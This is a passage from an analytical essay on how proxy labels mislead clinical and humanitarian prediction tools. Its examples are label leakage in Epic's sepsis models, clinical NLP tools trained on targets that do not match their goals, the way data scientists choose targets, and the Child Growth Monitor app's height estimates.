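Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran the stricter test at the same hospital. They used 77,582 hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The lactate test usually came first.

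The researchers represented each hospitalization by the patient's highest score up to a cutoff and moved the cutoff earlier. The last two columns of the table use the alert threshold of 6.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

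All three rows describe the same model and patients. Most of the model's strong performance at identifying sepsis in the first row comes from scores that arrive too late to matter, so a hospital that saw only that row would overestimate how useful the model is. In the last row, 5% of alerts are correct, which is about what random alerts would achieve, since 4.9% of hospitalizations involve sepsis.

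Data scientists call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information that follows from the outcome and would not be available when the prediction is needed. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis in a confused, feverish patient and orders a blood culture, and the order enters the patient's record. In the training data, patients with such orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the model learned to give them higher scores. The patient's score therefore rises because the doctor is worried. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

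The results for single orders fit this account. Excluding predictions made after the first blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding those made after the first order for fluids hardly changed it (0.61). Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect a serious infection, but they give fluids for many reasons. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. EHRIntelligence reported another evaluation, in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher alert thresholds.

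Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less data earlier in a stay. At the time of the first order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders in their records, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did.

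The method may also somewhat understate both models' performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had much longer to reach a high score. That could help explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5. The method is still realistic, because a long stay does give an alarm more chances to go off for no reason.

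### Seven hours before the label

Removing orders from the inputs would not fix a late label. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, tried to measure how late the label is. They wrote short descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A hospital that predicted the Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and started treatment at that time would, on average, treat seven hours later than these clinicians recommended.

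The survey shows only when clinicians thought treatment was justified, not when sepsis began in the eight patients. All eight descriptions were of patients who had sepsis, and the clinicians' answers couldn't cause side effects, so they may have chosen to treat earlier than they would on a busy ward. But actual orders also often came before patients met the criteria. Among the Michigan patients with sepsis who received antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before, and a quarter of the orders came more than 11 hours before.

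A developer could partly compensate by training a model to predict onset many hours ahead. But the right number of hours differs between patients, and the label contains no information about which patients need an earlier warning.

### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, which did not exist when the company developed the original model. The new version uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

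Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Singh and others in the group had also tested the original. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model caught, the alert came before the clinicians' first order by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. The main finding against the original model therefore does not apply to its successor.

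These figures still make the improvement look larger than it was. The earlier Michigan studies covered only patients admitted to the hospital, while the new one also included everyone who came to the emergency department. A model can easily rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle, and each such pair raises the AUROC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission. The second version had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The original model also benefited from the broader mix of patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues. The second version did better at all four, and this comparison on the same patients is the best evidence that it improved.

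The alerts were also live. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert counts as correct. This effect was probably small, because Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model for more than five months without showing anyone the scores.

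They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. For Sepsis-3, however, excluding predictions after the first culture or antibiotic could hardly have changed the result, because the researchers had already dated onset from those events. The SEP-1 results are more informative because its onset doesn't depend on such orders, and its AUROC fell only a little. Lactate tests are not part of Sepsis-3 either, and when the researchers counted only predictions before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, based on the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, but it also rises when more of the patients have sepsis, so the exclusion may have changed the mix of patients.

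The scores also depended on how sepsis was defined. The second version was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, yet its AUROC was highest for SEP-1 (0.94) and lowest for the Adult Sepsis Event (0.85). Dutta and colleagues mention a test of the original model that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had done in training. The AUROC in that test was 0.83, compared with 0.63 in Michigan. The hospitals also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

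Most alerts from the new model are still false. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The model's scores are also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, which a hospital would have to find some other way.

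### From prediction to treatment and survival

An AUROC, even one restricted to the hours before any order, measures only how well the model predicts sepsis. For the patient to benefit, the alert has to lead staff to treat earlier than they otherwise would have, and the earlier treatment has to help.

Studies disagree about whether sepsis alerts lead to earlier treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the original Epic model. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency department patients to usual care or to care by staff who could see the alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC.

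The MetroHealth trial also shows that an alert can be useful even if it predicts poorly. Its alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. A message that repeats what a doctor already suspects could still get a drug to the bedside faster. If that is how the alert helped, a hospital might get the same benefit from a simple rule that notifies the pharmacy whenever someone orders a blood culture.

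The largest study of survival concerns a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analyzed the 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

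The analysis avoids the timing problem in the original Epic model because every alert came before treatment. But all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and has no group without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward has enough staff or when a case is clear, and both could improve survival without help from the software. The result supports the view that prompt attention to an alert saves lives, but it is unknown how many of these patients would have received prompt attention without one.

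A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compares periods with and without visible alerts. In one health system, the Epic model became visible to clinicians on August 21, 2024. The researchers trained statistical models on 86,884 earlier hospital stays to estimate what would have happened without it in the 14,254 stays from then up to December 26. Observed mortality was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, and long stays were also less common than expected (5.56% against 7.95%). Antibiotic use was lower than expected too (43.52% against 47.04%), which counts against the worry that false alarms lead to overtreatment.

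These outcomes matter to patients, but the reduction in mortality is so large that the alert is unlikely to explain all of it. The reduction equals a third of all expected deaths among inpatients, whatever their illness. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths nationally, so if this health system is typical, the alert would have had to prevent almost every death involving sepsis. Other changes in the hospitals or their patients probably account for part of the difference. The period with alerts also ended in December, whereas the earlier period included a full winter, when respiratory infections are common.

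## Hospital tools whose goals were changed to fit the data

The care management and sepsis products were already in use when outside researchers examined their labels. Papers about unfinished tools describe an earlier stage, when developers can still look for another label or give up. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) studied such papers to learn why developers build clinical tools that cannot serve their original purpose.

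Researchers searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on clinical decision tools that use the free text in patients' records. Of the 72 results, ten remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not describe developing such a tool. For each paper, they took the clinical goal from the introduction, worked out what a model would have to predict to serve it, and compared this with the actual target variable. They found a mismatch in three papers, and in all three the developers had acknowledged it.

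### The best treatment for back pain

Most low back pain has no clear physical cause, so a diagnosis often doesn't settle which treatment to try. In *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients*, Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues (2024) worked on software to help clinicians choose the best treatment. Their data came from a spine center in Groningen, the Netherlands. Before a patient's first consultation there, one of four physician assistants chooses rehabilitation, anesthesiology (which offers injections such as nerve blocks), neurosurgery or a minimal option such as advice.

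To learn which treatment is best, a model would need data on how patients fared afterwards. The researchers had data only from the start of care, so they used the physician assistant's choice as the label. A model that predicted this label perfectly would send every patient where the assistants would have, including patients whose treatment then failed.

The researchers call for longer studies that include treatment results, and their patients had joined a study meant to run for ten years. But even ten years of follow-up would show only how patients did with the treatment they received. Finding the best treatment also requires estimating how they would have done with the other treatments. Estimating who benefits from care management involves the same difficulty.

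The experiment compared models with and without information from the letters that family doctors and specialists wrote to refer patients to the center. Software searched the letters for keywords, such as the Dutch for "rehabilitation", to identify what the sender had asked for. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are correct with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among the four options would score about 0.25 on their test set. Adding information from the letters raised the best model's score from 0.36 to 0.54.

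However, a request for rehabilitation is another professional's opinion about where the patient should go, and Fudickar and colleagues conclude that the sender influences the choice. The model may have learned mainly that the center often grants the request in the letter. This helps it predict the choice, much as doctors' orders helped the original Epic model identify sepsis, but it gives little information about whether rehabilitation works for that patient.

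In their abstract, the researchers conclude that the letters make such systems more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients". Kernahan and colleagues call this inaccurate because the model predicts referrals. The researchers also say in the abstract that accuracy is too low for clinical use. This suggests that the model needs to predict better, but it also needs to predict something other than referrals. The researchers explain only in the discussion that they could not tell whether the referrals were right.

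### Depression that nobody had diagnosed

Depression affects up to 20% of patients with cancer, according to *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024). Clinicians often miss it, partly because they have little time and concentrate on the cancer. The researchers wanted a model that would identify patients at risk during the first month of chemotherapy or radiotherapy, so that those patients could get support early.

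They used the records of 16,159 patients in a Californian health system. The label was whether a clinician had entered a diagnosis code for depression within a month of the start of treatment, and 437 patients (2.7%) had such a code. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20%, because it covers a single month and leaves out anyone with a diagnosis in the previous year. But however many cases were missed, each is labelled "no depression", and these are the patients the tool was supposed to help find.

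Diagnosis codes are easy to extract, and the researchers cite evidence that they agree reasonably well with clinicians' opinions. They also tried two labels that might reveal depression without a formal diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.74 for diagnoses, 0.75 for antidepressant prescriptions and 0.62 for referrals to a psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker. These scores don't measure how closely each label matches depression. Antidepressants also treat anxiety, and all three labels depend on somebody noticing that the patient is unwell.

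As with sepsis, an alert for a case that clinicians missed counts as a false alarm. At one threshold, the best model flagged 1,417 of the 5,387 patients in the test set, of whom 98 had been diagnosed with depression. Some of the other 1,319 may have had undiagnosed depression, and the alerts for those patients would have been the model's most useful.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to make the model fairer. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 1.6% of Asian patients and 3.2% of White patients. The model overestimated Asian patients' risk relative to these diagnoses, and de Hond and colleagues suggest recalibrating it within groups as a possible next step. That would lower Asian patients' scores. The records don't show whether Asian patients have less depression, which would make the lower scores more accurate, or whether clinicians miss it more often in them, which would make the lower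 scores less accurate.

Kernahan and colleagues object to a sentence in the discussion section that describes the model as identifying patients "at risk for depression". They consider it accurate but misleading because it omits that the model was trained only on formal diagnoses. The abstract is clearer because it reports how many patients "received a depression diagnosis" and calls for a better outcome label.

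A label doesn't have to depend on clinicians. In *Construction and verification of a depression risk prediction model for cancer survivors*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) used data on 2,279 people from an American national health survey and defined depression as a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9, a standard symptom questionnaire. Survivors differ from patients who are starting treatment, and a questionnaire score is still a proxy, but it can reveal depression that no doctor has noticed. To build a similar label, a hospital would have to give the questionnaire to all its new cancer patients for a while, and it might then decide to keep doing so instead of using a model.

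### Guidelines that clinicians did not always follow

In Queensland, Australia, hospital staff sort referrals to specialists by urgency. Category 1 patients should get an appointment within a month, category 2 within three months and category 3 within a year. State guidelines describe which patients belong in which category. In *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*, Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues (2023) wanted to automate the sorting for ear, nose and throat clinics, to save clinicians' time and treat similar patients alike.

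The researchers had 17,378 referrals from 2019 to 2022, along with the categories clinicians had chosen. Clinicians often departed from the guidelines, for reasons that included poor referral letters, limited resources, patients' other illnesses and differences in judgment. The researchers considered relabelling all the referrals too costly.

Kernahan and colleagues say the tool was trained on these past categories and that clinicians assigned them before the guidelines existed, but the original paper supports neither point. The guidelines were already in use, and the most successful method compared the medical terms in each letter with keywords that clinicians had chosen to represent the guidelines. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues used the past categories to weight and compare different methods, so the proxy was used mainly for testing.

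The best method agreed with clinicians on 53.8% of referrals, compared with about 33% for guessing. Some of the disagreements arose because the tool followed the guidelines and the clinicians did not. The guidelines put every adult with a head or neck mass in category 1, and the tool did this for all 101 such referrals, but clinicians had put 22 of them in category 2 and two in category 3. Those 24 referrals were counted as errors by the tool, so a method that copied the clinicians' departures from the guidelines would have scored higher.

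This example makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because all patients with this condition belong in the same category, and some of the 24 decisions may have had good medical reasons. The researchers acknowledge that agreement with past decisions is not the same as accuracy. They could have estimated accuracy directly by relabeling a few hundred referrals.

The abstract describes a method for sorting referrals "based on" the guidelines. Kernahan and colleagues find this wording misleading too, but it fairly describes how the method works. More seriously, the abstract gives the 53.8% agreement without mentioning that the clinicians often departed from the guidelines.

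Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language*, applied a standard quality checklist for prediction models to ten tools that sort referrals, and found no serious concern with the labels in either referral project. They rated the risk of bias from the outcome variable as low for the back-pain tool and unclear for the Queensland tool, and had little concern about whether either outcome was applicable. They included only studies that compared a tool with human sorting, so they took human decisions as the standard.

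Some referral tools are trained on information from later in a patient's care. The tool in *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening* (2025) uses family doctors' letters to predict, before a patient's first visit to a specialist, whether they have rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis or fibromyalgia. Unlike a record of how the patient was originally sorted, a later diagnosis can show that the sorting was wrong.

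### Reasons for carrying on

All three teams continued their projects. Kernahan and colleagues marked every reference to a goal, problem or benefit in the three papers and concluded that the teams had come to justify the work with goals different from their original ones.

In the depression and referral projects, the new goal was part of the original one. Both teams had wanted to improve decisions and save clinicians' time. According to Kernahan and colleagues, the data could not support better decisions but could still support faster ones. However, the two aims may depend on each other. If a tool repeats past mistakes, staff must either spend time checking its output or accept the mistakes. Kernahan and colleagues note that the papers do not discuss whether faster decisions would be worth having if they were no better.

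The back-pain project had the technical aim of measuring how much the referral letters improve predictions. That comparison only requires both models to use the same label, but the researchers must then assume that the improvement will carry over to a better label when one becomes available. This is not guaranteed, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that an input can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the goal. A doctor's request for rehabilitation could strongly predict referral to rehabilitation but only weakly predict recovery.

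Developers also have their own aims. Academic researchers can make a contribution by testing a new source of data, showing that automation is feasible or applying a method to a new problem. They can publish any of these results without building a tool that helps patients.

The three teams deserve credit for disclosing the problem, and Kernahan and colleagues relied on those disclosures to find it. A team that had said nothing might have passed their test. All three teams also called for further work before clinical use, and Lim Fung and colleagues classify both referral tools as prototypes. Kernahan and colleagues agree that other researchers can learn from reports of unsuccessful attempts, provided the limitations are clear.

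Another defense is that designers normally revise their goals, often because they discover that they have misunderstood the problem. Kernahan and colleagues argue that the teams here made no such discovery, since nobody concluded that missed depression or badly chosen back-pain treatments were not real problems. The teams adjusted their goals to the available data and left the original problems unsolved. Kernahan and colleagues call such problems "orphaned" and fear that later developers will forget them.

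The three teams may not all have changed their goals. Fudickar and colleagues state that they aimed to measure the value of the letters, and they may never have expected to identify the best treatment with these data. A published paper does not show what a team wanted at the beginning or in what order it made its decisions. The three papers are therefore better evidence that the projects' labels didn't match their motivations than that the teams changed their goals.

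They also provide little evidence of how common the mismatch is, as Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The other seven may have problems that their authors did not notice or report.

### How data scientists choose a target

Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed such decisions as they happened, following a corporate data science team for eighteen months for research published in 2019. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the team repeatedly changed its prediction task as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas describe this work as translating a broad aim into a specific prediction task through negotiation.

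The fifteen data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also revised their targets as they worked. They weighed five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and portability, meaning how easily other institutions could use the same target. These criteria often conflicted. The head of a team that built essay-scoring software considered predicting several outcomes at once, which might have been more valid, but found that it made the code less reliable. Another participant, who worked on mathematics software, could have validated models better with more tests but did not want to take up pupils' class time.

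Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants were stricter about performance than about validity because performance comes as a single number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. They identify five strategies that participants used when a target was unsatisfactory:

- Piggybacking: adopting a choice from earlier projects. The essay-scoring team took over a standard measure of performance and got a model that almost never gave the top mark. Some students made dozens of attempts to reach it.
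- Composing: combining several outcomes into one target.
- Swapping: replacing one outcome with another.
- Bridging: using a cheap measure and checking it against a better one that is available for only some people. One participant estimated pupils' reading ability from an early lesson and compared the estimates with test scores from a small share of schools.
- Refining: adjusting the definition of an outcome. One participant and a veterinarian went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections to define diseases in pets' records.

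Bridging and refining both involve a check against something closer to the goal, such as a proper test or an expert's reading of a case, but swapping does not have to. The participant who replaced a heart condition with kidney function still had a model of diabetes complications, but it would now pick out patients at risk of kidney disease, who may not be the ones at risk of the heart condition.

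Composing can bring a target closer to a construct, but it can also add new errors. One participant wanted to measure the work ethic of new college students. The participant predicted their high-school grades from their admission test scores and counted students whose grades were lower than predicted as having a poor work ethic. The participant later taught some of these students and found them more willing than others to copy homework. The measure also matched data on who stayed in college and graduated. This is some evidence of validity. However, the difference between actual and predicted grades also reflects other things that affect grades, such as illness, a part-time job or a strict teacher. Illness and money troubles can make students drop out too, so the match with graduation does not show that the measure captures work ethic.

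One participant did stop a project, which aimed to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. An early model predicted test results accurately, but the participant then realized that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, whereas the tool was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team found no way around this. The depression project had a similar problem, since its label also depended on a clinician's suspicion, and in both cases the problem could not have been detected from a good score. Kernahan and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance what would make them end a project. One such condition could be a label that exists only for patients whom doctors already suspect of being ill.

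Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied largely on the participants' memories, so the interviews show how such choices can happen but not how often.

### Choosing targets with instant feedback

Training a model for each possible target used to take so long that teams could compare only a few, but software can now do much of this work automatically. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this automation affects people's choice of target. Their 48 participants had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants used a survey of college students to choose a target for a model that would identify students whose mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did the same for academic performance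 in a separate task.

For each task, participants could choose one of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 options. One possible target for mental health was feeling worried about mental health or angry in class. When a participant selected a target, the software showed how well a model could predict it, measured by sensitivity. The researchers asked participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal.

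Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One made no recommendations, one ranked the targets by relevance, and one ranked them by sensitivity. The fourth gave top rank to targets that no other target beat on both measures. The researchers estimated relevance by using a language model to compare the wording of each target with that of the goal.

When participants had no recommendations, or had a ranking by sensitivity, they chose targets with higher sensitivity but less relevance than they did with the other two versions. The average difference in relevance was more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, participants tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones that were easier to predict. Guo and colleagues call this tendency "performance bias". Participants don't seem to have noticed it, because they rated their final choices as moderately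 relevant whichever version they used.

Two versions of the software displayed the relevance score, which is itself a proxy, so judging the results by that score could favor those versions. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with relevance scores based on participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets and found the same pattern.

Sensitivity was also easy to raise. A model that flags everybody finds every case, so its sensitivity is 100%. Joining two answers with "or" makes the outcome more common, which can raise sensitivity even if the model has learned nothing more about mental health. Participants might have been less tempted if the measure had also penalized false alarms.

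Guo and colleagues deliberately selected survey answers for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted. Professionals who know a field well might also resist the higher number. The researchers suggest that fast feedback makes the bias worse, but all four versions gave fast feedback, so the experiment did not test this. It showed that people make different choices when they can see an estimate of relevance next to a performance score.

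Such an estimate would have been less useful to the back-pain and depression teams. They already knew what was wrong with their labels, and their records did not show which treatment was best or who had undiagnosed depression.

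## Measuring a child's height by phone to find malnutrition

The developers of the Child Growth Monitor, a phone app from the German aid organization Welthungerhilfe, have described it in public since 2017, so its original aim is easier to trace than those of the hospital tools. They set out to find dangerously thin children. The version that researchers tested in Nepal, in a study published in 2026, estimates height. The study tested it only on children aged two to four.

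### Why replace the height board

Health workers usually measure a standing child against a wooden board with a sliding headpiece. World Vision's *Laser Height Device* reports that the boards are bulky and heavy, that those UNICEF approves cost about $500, and that young children often move or resist. In *Welthungerhilfe's Child Growth Monitor*, a case study by GSMA, the mobile operators' association that helped fund the app, a childcare worker in India recalls carrying the heavy instruments from house to house.

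The measurements are often wrong too. The developers complained on a project page for a hackers' congress in December 2017, CCC's *ChildGrowthMonitor*, that frontline workers in India frequently measured children badly, or skipped the measurement and faked the charts. A reliable survey of 400 children needed experienced staff, took about a month and cost about €30,000. Welthungerhilfe's 2020 announcement, *Early release of Child Growth Monitor*, put the share of correct malnutrition measurements at only 35%. It credited the figure to the Boston Consulting Group but did not explain what counted as correct.

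Trained people can measure well with a board, however. *Height Estimation of Children under Five Years using Depth Images* (Trivedi, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which six data collectors in Rajasthan each measured ten children twice. On average, all six earned the top rating for both accuracy and consistency. The app's developers also used hand measurements as ground truth for training it. The case for the app is therefore that busy workers with little training measure badly by hand and would do better with a phone.

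### Stunting, wasting and arm circumference

Stunting means a child is too short for their age, and it develops over a long time through poor food and repeated illness. Wasting means a child is too light for their height, which can happen within weeks. Wasting is more urgent because severely wasted children are at risk of death. The Global Financing Facility (2019) counted 150.8 million stunted and 50.5 million wasted children under five.

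Both measures use z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a child is from the median of a healthy reference population. A score below −2 counts as stunting or wasting, and a score below −3 counts as severe. Health workers can also check for acute malnutrition by measuring around the middle of the upper arm with a tape. A circumference under 12.5 cm indicates acute malnutrition, and one under 11.5 cm indicates that it is severe.

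Height alone cannot reveal wasting. According to WHO's *Weight-for-length BOYS Birth to 2 years (z-scores)*, the median weight of boys 55 cm long is 4.5 kg, and the cut-off for severe wasting is 3.6 kg. A perfect measurement of length would give the same result for a 55 cm boy who weighs 4.5 kg and one who weighs 3.5 kg, although the second needs treatment urgently. An older child who has lost a lot of weight in the past month is also still the same height.

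All these measures are proxies for nutrition, because they describe a child's body rather than what the child eats or absorbs. Short parents or an illness can also make a child short. About 2.3% of a healthy reference population falls below a z-score of −2 by definition, so some well-fed children count as stunted. Following a child over time doesn't remove the uncertainty, because healthy children also have frequent spurts and slowdowns in both height and weight, as IFPRI's *Rethinking growth monitoring and promotion in low and middle income countries* explains.

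A child of normal height and weight may also lack iron or vitamin A. Nutritionists usually call such deficiencies "hidden hunger". Welthungerhilfe India's *Digital Innovation to fight hunger* presents the app as a way to fight hidden hunger, but measuring height, weight or arm circumference cannot reliably detect it.

### From wasting to height

In 2017, the developers planned to scan children under five, estimate their height and weight, and use these to calculate the wasting rate. They expected the app to be ready for promotion at scale by August 2018, according to Welthungerhilfe's pitch from early that year, *Child Growth Monitor*. In March, Schwarz (2018) called the results of a first test in India promising in *Child Growth Monitor App detects Hunger*, although the team had not yet built the system for machine learning.

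Six months later, Moninger, the organization's innovation director, gave a much bleaker assessment in *The Child Growth Monitor*, a set of slides from September 2018. Moninger wrote that the current version could not measure height or weight, and that scanning took longer than measuring by hand and was more exhausting for the child. About 80% of the 72 scans the team had analyzed had at least one fault, such as other people in the picture. Moninger described research on estimating weight as "far from required accuracy".

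Moninger planned to reduce the error in weight estimates to 5 kg by the end of 2019, 2 kg by June 2020 and 0.1 kg by December 2020. The median one-year-old boy weighs 9.6 kg and the underweight cut-off is 7.7 kg, according to WHO's *Weight-for-age BOYS Birth to 5 years (z-scores)*, so an error of 2 kg could make an underweight boy look average.

Public descriptions of the app did not reflect these doubts. In January 2019, Onmanorama's *AI app with Microsoft Azure to tackle malnutrition in India* reported that the app took measurements, including height and the circumferences of the head and upper arm, "down to the millimetre".

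Arm circumference was the first measure to be postponed. The app was supposed to replace manual measurements of height and weight by the end of GSMA's grant in September 2020, and manual measurements of arm circumference "later". GSMA gives no reason for the delay.

The project still included weight at that point, and the reported results exceeded the targets. The app was meant to estimate height to within 12 mm in 50% of scans and weight to within 210 g in 30%. It did so in just over 51% of scans for height and 61% for weight. But these targets were far looser than Moninger's goal of 6 mm and 100 g. An app could meet them with half its height estimates and 70% of its weight estimates outside the margins, and the published figures do not show how far outside this app's estimates fell.

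A year later, Trivedi and colleagues reported only on height. Their data collectors had also weighed the children and measured their arms, so missing labels cannot explain the narrower focus. Neither they nor GSMA mentions a decision to drop weight. The most likely reason is that the weight estimates were not accurate enough, as Moninger had warned, but the 2020 results make this less certain. The researchers who tested the app in Nepal list weight as future work.

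The age range also became narrower. Welthungerhilfe's *Child Growth Monitor*, an entry for 2019 and 2020 in a public register of aid projects, describes an app for children aged 6 to 59 months. Trivedi and colleagues included only children who could stand, usually from the age of two. The Nepal study left out children under 24 months because the app only works if a child stands still, and health workers normally measure younger children lying down. The researchers call the excluded group, aged 6 to 24 months, critically important for preventing stunting.

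Some descriptions of the app still give its earlier goal despite these changes. IRCAI's *Child Growth Monitor* (2025), an entry in a list of AI projects, presents the app as a way to identify both stunting and wasting in children aged 6 to 59 months.

### How an error of 1.4 cm changes a diagnosis

In an ordinary photograph, a short person nearby can look as tall as a taller person farther away. The app therefore uses a phone with an infrared sensor that measures the distance to each point on the child's body. Trivedi and colleagues converted these distances into depth images and trained a neural network on 87,131 of them, using heights measured with a height board as the labels.

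The researchers tested the network on 57,064 images of 1,306 other children. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.4 cm in either direction, and 70.3% were within 1.4 cm of the measured height. The researchers chose this margin because 1.4 cm is the limit of acceptable accuracy in SMART, a standard method for nutrition surveys. They concluded that their solution "can accurately detect stunting", but did not report how many stunted children it identified.

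In SMART, however, the limit applies to a measurer's average difference from an expert supervisor over ten children. An average difference above 0.6 cm counts as poor, and above 1.4 cm the measurer fails. A child's diagnosis depends on a single measurement, and errors in other children's heights cannot cancel out an error in that one.

For height, the z-score is

z = (height − median height for age and sex) / standard deviation

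For boys aged exactly three years, WHO's *Height-for-age BOYS 2 to 5 years (percentiles)* gives a median of 96.08 cm and a standard deviation of 3.71 cm. A boy this age is classified as stunted if his z-score is below −2, which corresponds to a height of about 88.7 cm. A boy who is 88.0 cm tall has a z-score of (88.0 − 96.08) / 3.71 = −2.18 and is stunted. If a phone overestimates his height by 1.4 cm, his z-score becomes (89.4 − 96.08) / 3.71 = −1.80 and he is no longer classified as stunted.

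An error of this size can change whether a three-year-old boy is classified as stunted if he is between about 87.3 and 90.1 cm tall. Few boys of that age in a healthy population are that short. But if 36% of the three-year-old boys in a district were stunted, as among the children in the Nepal study, and their heights were normally distributed with the same spread as in the WHO table, more than a quarter of all the district's three-year-old boys would be within 1.4 cm of the cut-off.

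Errors like these can cancel out in an average. The table shows four hypothetical boys, all exactly three years old.

| True height | Error | Estimated height | True status | Status from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.0 cm | +1.4 cm | 89.4 cm | Stunted | Not stunted |
| 88.2 cm | +1.4 cm | 89.6 cm | Stunted | Not stunted |
| 89.2 cm | −1.4 cm | 87.8 cm | Not stunted | Stunted |
| 89.4 cm | −1.4 cm | 88.0 cm | Not stunted | Stunted |

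The estimates have an average error of zero and give the correct stunting rate of 50%. They would be good enough for a survey that needed only the rate, but a health worker relying on them would refer the wrong two boys.

Trivedi and colleagues also applied SMART's test for measurers to the network, using scans by the same six data collectors. Its average difference from the supervisor's measurements was poor but acceptable for all six. Its consistency between two rounds of scans was poor for four of them and failed the test for the other two. By this standard, people measuring with boards did clearly better than the network.

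### The test in Nepal

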